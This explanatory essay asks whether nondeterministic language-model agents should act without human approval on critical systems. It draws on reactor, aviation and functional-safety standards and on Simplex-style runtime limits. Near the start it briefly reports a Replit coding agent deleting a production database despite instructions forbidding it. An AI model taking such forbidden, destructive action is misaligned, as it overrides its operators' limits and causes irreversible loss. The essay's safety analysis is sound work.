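# Should Stochastic AI Agents Ever Receive Unattended Authority over Critical Systems?

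## What the question means

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out over several steps, using tools such as a command line or a database connection. Companies already let agents take many of those steps without anyone approving them. An agent can act differently when it gets the same task twice, because language models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers have long tried to keep nondeterminism out of machinery that can kill people.

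In a nuclear reactor, a protection channel compares a sensor reading with a limit and helps to shut the reactor down if the reading passes that limit. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends in its guide to reactor instrumentation that such a system always produce the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, within a guaranteed minimum and maximum time. A coding agent with permission to change a company's live database offers no such guarantee, and may write different commands when given the same instruction twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

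Nobody asks a person to approve the reactor shutdown, though. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015) refers reviewers to an engineering standard that requires automatic action when events move too fast for an operator. So some of the most closely regulated software is designed to act without a person. The objection to the database agent must therefore concern what sort of machine it is and how much anyone knows about how often it goes wrong, not just the fact that it acts without a person.

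### Approval, interruption and review

A human gate is a point at which an action waits until a person approves it. Under full approval, every action with real effects has such a gate. If the agent proposes to drop a database table while the reviewer is at lunch, nothing happens until the reviewer returns and approves it. Under supervision with power to interrupt, the agent proceeds unless the person watching stops it, so it drops the table if the reviewer is at lunch. In review after the fact, a person reads a log of what the agent has already done. The reviewer can correct a bad habit before the next occasion, but can repair the damage only if it is reversible.

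Unattended authority means permission to carry out an action with real effects without a person approving it first. This definition covers an agent that acts under live supervision, as well as one whose work someone checks once a week. Live supervision can be nearly as effective as prior approval when the process is slow. If a tank takes an hour to overfill, a supervisor has plenty of time to step in. A supervisor couldn't step in when an agent deletes a database table, because the deletion takes less time than reading the command.

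A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or large and hard-to-reverse loss. Reactors and flight controls qualify, as does a database that holds a hospital's only copy of its medication orders, but a database of a developer's scratch data does not. Authority can be granted for particular actions, so an agent may be free to read a critical database but need a person's approval to delete a row.

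### Where an agent's randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature. Code called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

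*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. The model scores them 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so a decoder that samples from them at random will do something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, while raising the temperature to 2 lowers that probability to 45%.

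The decoder makes its random choices with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. An engineer can therefore repeat a sampled run exactly by fixing the seed, the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions.

In a chatbot, a different token often changes only the phrasing. In an agent, other software turns the tokens into a command, the command changes something in the world, and the result feeds into the model's next step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database conditions that differ by a few tokens, `WHERE status = 'active'` and `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')`. A delete command with the second condition would remove every pending record in the table as well as the active ones.

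Turning off sampling does not guarantee that a model's output never varies, though many people assume it does. At temperature zero the decoder normally takes the highest-scoring token, but the scores themselves can vary because of rounding. Computers hold most numbers to a limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digit from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software chooses its order of addition partly by the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other prompts share the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it can diverge. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changes in batch size, caused by changes in server load, as the main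 reason outputs vary.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on small open models by running the same text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs never differed. For one model, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Because an answer contains many tokens, even rare changes can affect many answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, with a coarser number format and without the remedy the paper tested, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs.

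Engineers can remove this variation with a higher-precision number format, which produced no swaps in the same measurements but needed roughly twice the memory and computation. A team could also miss the variation by testing only with 512-token inputs. One model showed no batch effect at that length, but at 384 tokens and smaller batch sizes, about half of all steps had some numerical difference.

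The arithmetic for a given batch shape repeats exactly, so none of this variation is strictly random. But a customer of a shared service can't see or choose the batch, so the variation is effectively random to whoever grants the permissions. Even when the arithmetic is the same, the agent's environment can differ because records and web pages change and tools time out. Cloud providers may also install a new version of a model under the same name, a source of variation that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists and that setting a seed can't remove.

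### Random, learned and opaque

People who call an agent "nondeterministic" sometimes mean that it learned its behaviour from data instead of following written rules, or that nobody can inspect it and see why it acted as it did. Being random, being learned and being impossible to inspect are separate properties. A program that shuffles a list with random numbers is nondeterministic, but a person wrote every line and anyone can read it. A small decision tree trained on loan records is learned, but it always gives the same answer for the same input and fits on a page. A buyer can't inspect firmware if the supplier refuses to disclose the code, though people wrote it and its outputs may never vary for the same input. A large language model, as companies usually run it, is random, learned and almost impossible to inspect, which is probably why people confuse the three properties.

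Fixed random seeds and arithmetic that doesn't vary with batch size remove the nondeterminism, but the model's behavior is still learned, just as hard to interpret, and can still fail in ways nobody foresees. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, contrasts such a model with a calculator. A programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that a sum gives the same result whether or not it is typed with them. No comparable rule forces a language model to treat two wordings of one request alike. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and current ones may be much less sensitive, but this sensitivity can occur without any random sampling.

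A database agent could be made fully deterministic, so that the same prompt always yields the same command. It might respond to "Remove the test accounts" by deleting the accounts marked as tests, but to "Clear out the test accounts" by emptying the whole table, every time. Testing the first prompt a thousand times would not reveal the fault in the second, and every copy of the agent in every company would share that fault.

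Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs) from robustness (stable behaviour when wording or conditions shift) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual failures). Removing randomness makes an agent more consistent, but not necessarily more robust or predictable. Consistency helps engineers replay an incident step by step and tell whether a change in behaviour came from a change they made, but it isn't a reason to remove a human approval step.

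Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. The output of analogue equipment changes smoothly with its input, so good results at two test points support a conclusion about the points between them. Small design errors in digital systems can break that inference. Reviewers following the NRC's *Review Process for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016) therefore rely heavily on how disciplined the development process was, and treat testing as one part of the evidence.

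### Failure probabilities for software that never varies

A deterministic program can have a probability of failure, even though it doesn't wear out and is either right or wrong on any given input. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli gave the standard explanation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The program's environment supplies its inputs more or less at random, so its errors arrive at random too. Zhao adds that the assessor's ignorance is another source of uncertainty, because nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger the faults.

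Three terms make this exact. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The operational profile is the set of situations that the system meets in real use, with how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails dangerously on one demand drawn from that profile. For a deterministic program Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands *x*:

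probability of failure on demand = Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is how often demand *x* occurs, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent whose behavior varies between runs, *F*(*x*) is the probability that it fails dangerously on *x*.

Take an invented agent that handles three kinds of request on a live database.

| Request | Share of demands | Chance of dangerous failure | Contribution |
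|---|---|---|---|
| Add a record | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Change a column | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| Delete old rows | 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.00020 |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.00025 |

The total is one dangerous failure in 4,000 demands. At a company where deletions make up 10% of requests and additions 85%, the same agent's figure rises to 0.00205, about one in 490. If the demands are independent and the rate holds steady, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in *n* demands is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the probability of failure on demand. Over a thousand demands, that gives 22% at the first company and 87% at the second.

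A deterministic program could produce the same table. "1 in 50" would then mean that one deletion request in fifty contains whatever triggers the fault. The practical difference is that a deterministic fault recurs on every retry until someone finds and fixes it, while a random one may disappear on the second attempt and be much harder to trace. The probability is equally meaningful in both cases, and safety engineers already use it to grade systems, as in the four safety integrity levels of the industrial standard IEC 61508.

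The number of faults in a system doesn't show how often it will fail. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Failure rates are harder to establish for agents than for reactors. A protection channel's dangerous failures are mostly failures to act, whereas an agent can do the most harm by acting when it shouldn't. One failure in 4,000 single commands is also very different from one in 4,000 afternoon-long tasks, so someone has to define what counts as a demand. The rate applies only to one version of the agent in one pattern of use, so a new model or a new kind of customer can invalidate it.

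There are three broad answers to whether an agent should ever hold unattended authority over a critical system. The first is that some actions, such as those that can kill or can't be undone, should always require a person's approval, however good the agent's record. The second is that an agent can act without human approval once there is enough evidence that its probability of failure on demand, in its intended use, is low enough for the harm at stake. The third is that an agent may act alone only within fixed limits, enforced by simple mechanisms outside the agent that engineers have verified separately.

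## What safety standards ask of unpredictable and learned software

Chemical plants, railways and airlines had to decide when a machine may act without a person long before language models existed. The most general rules they use are in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It dates from the late 1990s, and the standards for cars and process plants were derived from it. It mainly addresses harm to people and the environment, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, also lets companies apply it to systems that protect equipment or products.

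Under safety standards, whether a program may act alone depends mainly on how people specified, built and checked it, and much less on its record of past successes. Neural networks fit this approach poorly, and standards committees are still writing rules for them.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

An engineer applying IEC 61508 first works out what could go wrong in the plant, then chooses the technology. In an invented example, a tank of flammable liquid has an ordinary control system that lets it overfill once in ten years on average, and an overfill starts a fire. The owner decides to tolerate one such fire in 50,000 years. A separate shutdown system, which closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, must therefore stop all but one overfill in 5,000. If a basin around the tank would safely contain nine overfills in ten, the shutdown system would have to stop all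 but one in 500.

The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales. A system that has to act no more than once a year is in low-demand mode, and its target is a probability of failure on demand. A system that acts more often, or all the time, has a target in dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the bands in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The last column here converts each band's highest hourly rate into an average interval between dangerous failures.

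| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at the highest hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 years |
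| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 11,400 years |

The tank's shutdown system needs SIL 3 without the basin and SIL 2 with it.

Papers on AI sometimes give only the strict end of the SIL 4 band. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is roughly 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, but SIL 4 allows almost ten times that rate. IEC also makes 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour the lowest rate that anyone can set as a target for a single system, because the committee doubts that engineers can do better with anything as complex as a computer.

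The same paper uses the Copenhagen Metro as an example. The equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes and controls their speed is SIL 4, and the door controls are SIL 3. The paper compares these levels with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and adds that railways don't currently use AI where they need the higher levels. Accuracy has to be converted to an hourly failure rate before the two can be compared. A camera system that classifies one image a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. For the system to stay under 10<sup>−8</sup> dangerous failures per hour, fewer than one in 3.6 billion of those errors could lead to danger. Many of the errors would be harmless and the next image would correct others, so 99% accuracy doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, but the gap between 36 errors an hour and the limit is very large.

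The choice of scale also matters. The invented database agent described earlier failed dangerously once in 4,000 requests. That looks like SIL 3 on the low-demand scale, but the scale doesn't apply to an agent that handles one request an hour. At that pace, the agent would fail dangerously once in 4,000 hours, or about every five and a half months, which is 25 times the highest rate allowed for even SIL 1.

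### Why software earns its grade through its development

Manufacturers can measure how often valves and relays wear out, and engineers can combine those rates into a failure rate for a whole system. Software failures, however, are systematic, meaning they come from faults in design or specification. The IEC accepts in its draft standard that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures. It still lets developers claim that a safety function meets its target failure rate if they have met all of the standard's requirements.

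For software, those requirements are mostly techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing. The 2010 edition grades each technique at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". At SIL 1 it highly recommends tests that enter every subroutine. At SIL 2 the tests should also run every statement, and at SIL 3 they should take every branch. SIL 4 adds a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program closes a valve if the level is high and the pump is running. The tests must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the level high, and one with only the pump running.

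Daniels and Tudor give a simple reason to distrust a long record of successful runs, which might seem a better guide than a list of techniques. They imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times in a row, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Anyone who had watched the successful runs would have been very confident in it. The program fails because it keeps the counter's value from one run to the next, and agents carry over a great deal, including a growing record of the conversation and the files they have already changed.

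Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing on random samples of realistic inputs, most strongly at SIL 4. But a high SIL would need a very large amount of failure-free testing, so in practice developers depend on the techniques.

Aviation has gone further and keeps failure rates out of software grading. DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for airborne software from the US standards body RTCA, sets five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and Level E is for software that can't affect safety. Software must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. According to Daniels and Tudor, the guidance warns that meeting a level does not imply any failure rate, and that safety engineers can't use a software failure rate in their calculations as they would a hardware one.

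Two parts of DO-178C matter most here, traceability and structural coverage. For traceability, developers must link each requirement through the design to the source code that implements it, and link the code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must exercise every decision in both directions, and at Level A they must meet the same strict criterion as at SIL 4. Developers must write the tests from the requirements, not to cover particular lines of code. If a line never runs during testing, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Measuring coverage therefore helps find mismatches between the requirements and the code.

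### Where a neural network falls short

ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 one by one and notes which still work for AI. Most still apply to the ordinary code that runs a neural network, but applying them to the network's parameters, the numbers it learns from data, is a problem.

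**Requirements traced to code.** If a car's camera must detect every pedestrian, someone has to define a pedestrian. TR 5469 points out how hard it is to list every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. Developers of a learned detector instead collect thousands of labelled pictures, which replace the specification. The resulting network contains no statement that an engineer can trace to a requirement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same point about design, saying that it determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

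It may be possible to write safety requirements for learned software that does a narrow job. Existing standards for person-detecting sensors divide the task into measurable requirements, such as how many pixels must return a value within a given tolerance, and these apply whatever technology the sensor uses. Nobody has a comparable set of requirements for "keep the unit running well and do nothing dangerous", which is closer to what a plant manager would ask of an agent.

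A neural network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, with few or no branches, so a single test picture can run almost every line of its code. The developer learns very little from full statement coverage, because the differences in behaviour come from the parameters and from the pictures that nobody tried. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so covering more of the code helps to cover more of the problem. According to TR 5469, most learned models lack that match, so many existing test techniques become inefficient or don't work at all.

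A reviewer can read the software libraries that run a neural network, but the network's learned logic is harder to review because its parameters may number in the billions and don't encode knowledge in a form that resembles human reasoning. It is also harder to fix one hazard without affecting others. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually give each hazard its own safeguard and test each safeguard separately. In a neural network, adding training pictures to deal with one hazard can change how the network handles the others.

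**Bounded behaviour.** Engineers can limit how long a network takes to answer, since it does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and developers can cap the number of steps an agent takes. It is much harder to bound the answer itself. TR 5469 describes experiments in which researchers drastically changed a network's output by altering a picture in ways a person would not notice, or by putting stickers on physical objects. Formal proof works for parts of such a system but hardly ever for the whole.

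None of these four problems comes from randomness, so a fully deterministic agent would still have all of them.

### How much evidence supports grading by process

One could argue that it hardly matters whether a neural network meets these demands, because nobody has shown that the demands work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it reasonable in principle to require stricter practices for more critical software, but they found little hard evidence that the practices improve the chances of success. They thought it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the finished system. Even for mathematical proof of software, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

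They also object to the logic of a standard that ties practices to failure rates. Good practice is meant to prevent or remove faults, so it is evidence that a program may have no faults, but not that a program with some remaining faults fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter without matching progress in ways to check whether a system meets them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10<sup>−7</sup>, and a later British reactor proposal called for 10<sup>−9</sup>.

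Defenders of the process rules reply that disciplined development leaves fewer faults and makes the remaining ones easier to find. The second claim is easier to support. When a conventional program gives a wrong output, an engineer can trace the error to the line responsible, correct it, and work out which other parts the change affects. Faults also tend to cluster, so finding one gives the engineer a good idea of where to look for more. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a large numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no known defect. That study doesn't show that the process rules reduce the number of faults.

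The rules also offer little protection against a wrong requirement. In 2018 and 2019, software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft until they crashed was doing what its specification required. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, does not accept disciplined development as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

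The objection is good, but it does little for the case for agents. If an agent deletes the wrong records, there is no line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or reword its instructions, but either change might alter its behaviour on tasks that used to go well. Anyone who rejects process evidence for an agent needs other evidence instead, and the obvious candidate is a measured failure rate.

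### AI in the current and coming editions of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates one use of AI in a table of design techniques. The entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", refers to using AI to diagnose and correct faults while a system runs. The standard makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses it at those levels must justify the choice in writing and agree it with the assessor.

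This entry covers only fault correction, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety systems. The rest of the standard, with its traced requirements and coverage targets, keeps a neural network from performing the safety function itself. TR 5469 mentions that the committee is reviewing the entry and that some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

The next edition sorts AI by how well engineers know how to check it, using three classes from TR 5469:

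- Class I technology is AI that developers can build and review entirely under existing safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand would qualify.
- Class II technology meets those standards only in part, but developers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- Class III technology is AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

One product can contain components of several classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

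Under the 2025 draft, the standard applies to Class I software and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. For Class III, developers can use SILs only for the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. At that stage, IEC still listed both the general part (IEC, 2026) and the software part (IEC, 2026) as in development, so the 2010 edition remained the published one.

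TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469, which contains only advice. No clause in TR 5469 is mandatory, although courts may still take it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice, as the safety specialist Ladkin explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024). The first part of TS 22440 contains requirements, for use alongside existing safety standards. The project started in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until both TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 are in force, a developer with a Class II component has advice to follow but no complete set of requirements to certify against.

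### Cars, aircraft and nuclear sites

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 on functions that fall short even when nothing is broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses the example of a learned model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. Engineers divide the safety requirements for the whole vehicle function among its parts under ISO 26262, then assign the AI-related ones to the model and handle those under ISO/PAS 8800. They don't need ISO 21448 because this function uses no camera or radar.

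ISO/PAS 8800 also covers where developers get requirements for a model that has no conventional specification. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they derive them iteratively from sources that include a definition of the inputs the model will receive, safety analysis, and shortcomings found on the road. This requires a function narrow enough for someone to define its inputs.

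The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020 with a third edition in 2023, covers vehicles with no human driver in charge. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use, and it lists hazards and common reasoning mistakes that the argument has to address. It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. A manufacturer could in principle write a safety case for any machine, including an agent, but the hazards listed in UL 4600 are mostly vehicle hazards.

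Researchers have flown aircraft with learned controls for decades. Ladkin describes NASA test flights over the Mojave desert in the early 2000s, with a pilot aboard, in which an adaptive neural network helped a modified F-15 fighter respond normally after losing some of its control surfaces. Certifying such a system to carry passengers is harder, and regulators have begun with modest uses. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers AI that assists a crew or works with it as a team, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a first set of proposed rules for comment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates models that finish learning before service from models that keep learning. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap is binding, and a joint standard on the development process, ARP6983/ED-324, was still in draft in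 2025.

Britain's nuclear regulator has commissioned research but has not yet written specific rules. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard, recommends analysing the whole system around an AI component, including the people who use it, before analysing the component. It mostly assumes that the model has finished learning, because the developer of a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. The study describes this as infeasible in most cases. An agent that saves notes for later tasks may raise a similar difficulty, since its behaviour changes even though its parameters don't.

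Adelard's study mentions summarizing plant data for operators and drafting safety documents as possible uses of language models. It also raises the concern that the commercial software nuclear sites buy will increasingly contain code written by language models. But neither it nor any of the other documents sets out how to qualify a general-purpose language-model agent for a safety function. TS 22440 comes closest, because BSI, the British standards body, describes it as applicable to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, but being in scope won't help an agent that belongs in Class III.

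### A plant agent under TR 5469

Suppose the owner of the flammable-liquid tank buys a language-model agent that reads alarms, sensor data, manuals and operator messages, and can issue commands to plant equipment. Under TR 5469, the agent's class depends on the type of AI and its usage level depends on the job, so the same agent can have several usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | The agent's job at the plant |
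|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | Closes the inlet valve when it judges the tank too full |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, with no automated decisions | Tells operators that a level sensor in the shutdown system looks faulty |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | Writes code for the shutdown controller |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't decide automatically | Writes code for a safety display that only informs operators |
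| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Changes the speed of the pump that fills the tank |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Reads a copy of the plant's data and drafts maintenance reports |

TR 5469 doesn't classify language models by name, but one of its examples helps to classify the plant agent. A warehouse robot uses a neural network to judge distances from camera images and stops if something is too close. The network is Class II because its developers can define the correct output for a given image, decide which range of images to test, and fix in advance when testing is complete. The plant agent's input is any text or data that might reach it, and its output is any sequence of commands that its tools allow, so no one can write down the correct output for each case. The agent therefore belongs in Class III. A vendor could argue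 for Class II if the agent only chose among five pump speeds from a few sensor readings, but an ordinary controller could do that job.

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469, they knew of no set of methods that would sufficiently reduce the risk of using Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. Levels A1 and A2 differ in whether the AI can make decisions automatically, which is close to the difference between unattended authority and requiring human approval. Because the finding covers both levels, adding an operator's approval would not make the agent acceptable inside the safety system. The agent could be used only at Level D, and even there the owner would have to consider who acts on its maintenance reports, since a wrong one could mislead a technician.

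A real company would probably want the pump job at Level C first, since the agent would never touch the shutdown system. Suppose the agent sometimes sets the pump too fast, so that the tank threatens to overfill once a year instead of once in ten years. With the basin in place, the shutdown system was previously allowed to fail once in 500 demands. To keep fires as rare as before, it can now fail only once in 5,000, so the company would have to replace its SIL 2 system with a SIL 3 one, even though the agent controls only the pump.

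Ladkin also argues that TR 5469's advice can't simply carry over to controllers like the one in NASA's F-15, because its description of AI doesn't fit them. TR 5469 describes an AI component as a store of learned knowledge that produces outputs such as predictions. The F-15 controller produces commands, which change the situation it reads next. The paper doesn't cover language models, but an agent that adjusts a pump and then reads the new tank level works in the same kind of loop.

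To bring the pump job down to Level D, the owner would need what TR 5469 calls "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". In this plant, that means equipment outside the agent that stops a bad pump setting from putting any extra demand on the shutdown system.

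## Fixed limits around a component that cannot be verified

At the plant with the flammable-liquid tank, an ordinary level controller could override the agent's pump settings before the tank got too full. The controller reads one sensor, and engineers can test its few rules completely. With this fixed limit in place, they only have to prove that it stops the choices that could cause harm, not that the agent always chooses well. That is much easier to prove when the danger depends on one number.

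### The Simplex design

Control engineers call this arrangement Simplex. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, a simple safe controller, and a rule for switching between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

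The safe controller can do less than the complex one because it only needs to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. At the plant, the agent might weigh electricity prices against the production schedule, while the safe controller can only slow the pump.

The switching rule is harder to design. Suppose the tank's shutdown system trips at 5 metres, the pump raises the level by 1 centimetre a second at full speed and takes 20 seconds to stop, and the limit checks the level every 5 seconds. The level could keep rising for up to 25 seconds after it reaches the switching point, so the limit has to take over at 4.75 metres, or lower to allow for sensor error. At 4.9 metres the level is still below the trip point, but a pump running at full speed can no longer stop in time to prevent a trip.

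Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't safe. If a car can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, its speed *v* has to satisfy

*v*<sup>2</sup> ≤ 2*ad*

If a car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, then 25 metres from a wall it can go no faster than 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, to stop in time. The formula doesn't depend on the driver, so the same proof holds for a person, a neural network or a language model, and engineers don't need to repeat it when someone updates the complex controller. This matters a lot for agents, because a cloud provider may replace the model under the same name.

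### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers use the term runtime assurance for putting fixed limits around a controller that cannot be verified. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor radioed for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compares the path of that recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain, and acts when the path would come too close. The unverified controller here was the human pilot. The standards body ASTM has since published a runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269.

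The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From this, the designers concluded that the system wouldn't annoy pilots if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. People may disconnect a limit that blocks too much good work.

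### How much risk remains

If an agent proposes a harmful action with probability *p* on each demand, and the limit misses a fraction *m* of those actions, the probability that harm gets through is

residual risk = *p* × *m*

The invented database agent proposes a dangerous command once in 4,000 demands. A limit that misses one such command in 100 would let one through in 400,000 demands. At the plant, the agent once a year chooses a pump setting that would overfill the tank. A limit that misses one such setting in ten would return this to once in ten years, the rate before the agent was installed, so the owner could keep the SIL 2 shutdown system. SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, which is much easier to demonstrate for a level controller than for a language model.

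But *m* has to be the share of this agent's dangerous errors that the limit misses. Deletions cause 80% of the database agent's dangerous failures. Suppose the limit misses 1% of harmful column changes but half of harmful deletions. An engineer who tests it on 90 harmful column changes and 10 harmful deletions will see about six misses and put *m* at 6%. For the mix of errors the agent makes, *m* is about 40%. Harm then gets through about once in 10,000 demands, while the engineer expects once in 67,000. The limit's misses must not be concentrated on the mistakes the agent tends to make.

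The limit also shouldn't share parts with the system that protects the plant when the limit fails. If the pump's limit and the shutdown system read the same level sensor, one stuck sensor disables both. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in nuclear plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

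### Doer, checker and fallback

Designers of automated vehicles divide the work in a similar way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a learned "doer" uses camera and other sensor data to propose steering and speed. A "checker" evaluates the proposals. A selector then passes them on, rejects them, or hands control to a "fallback" that brings the car to a condition of minimal risk.

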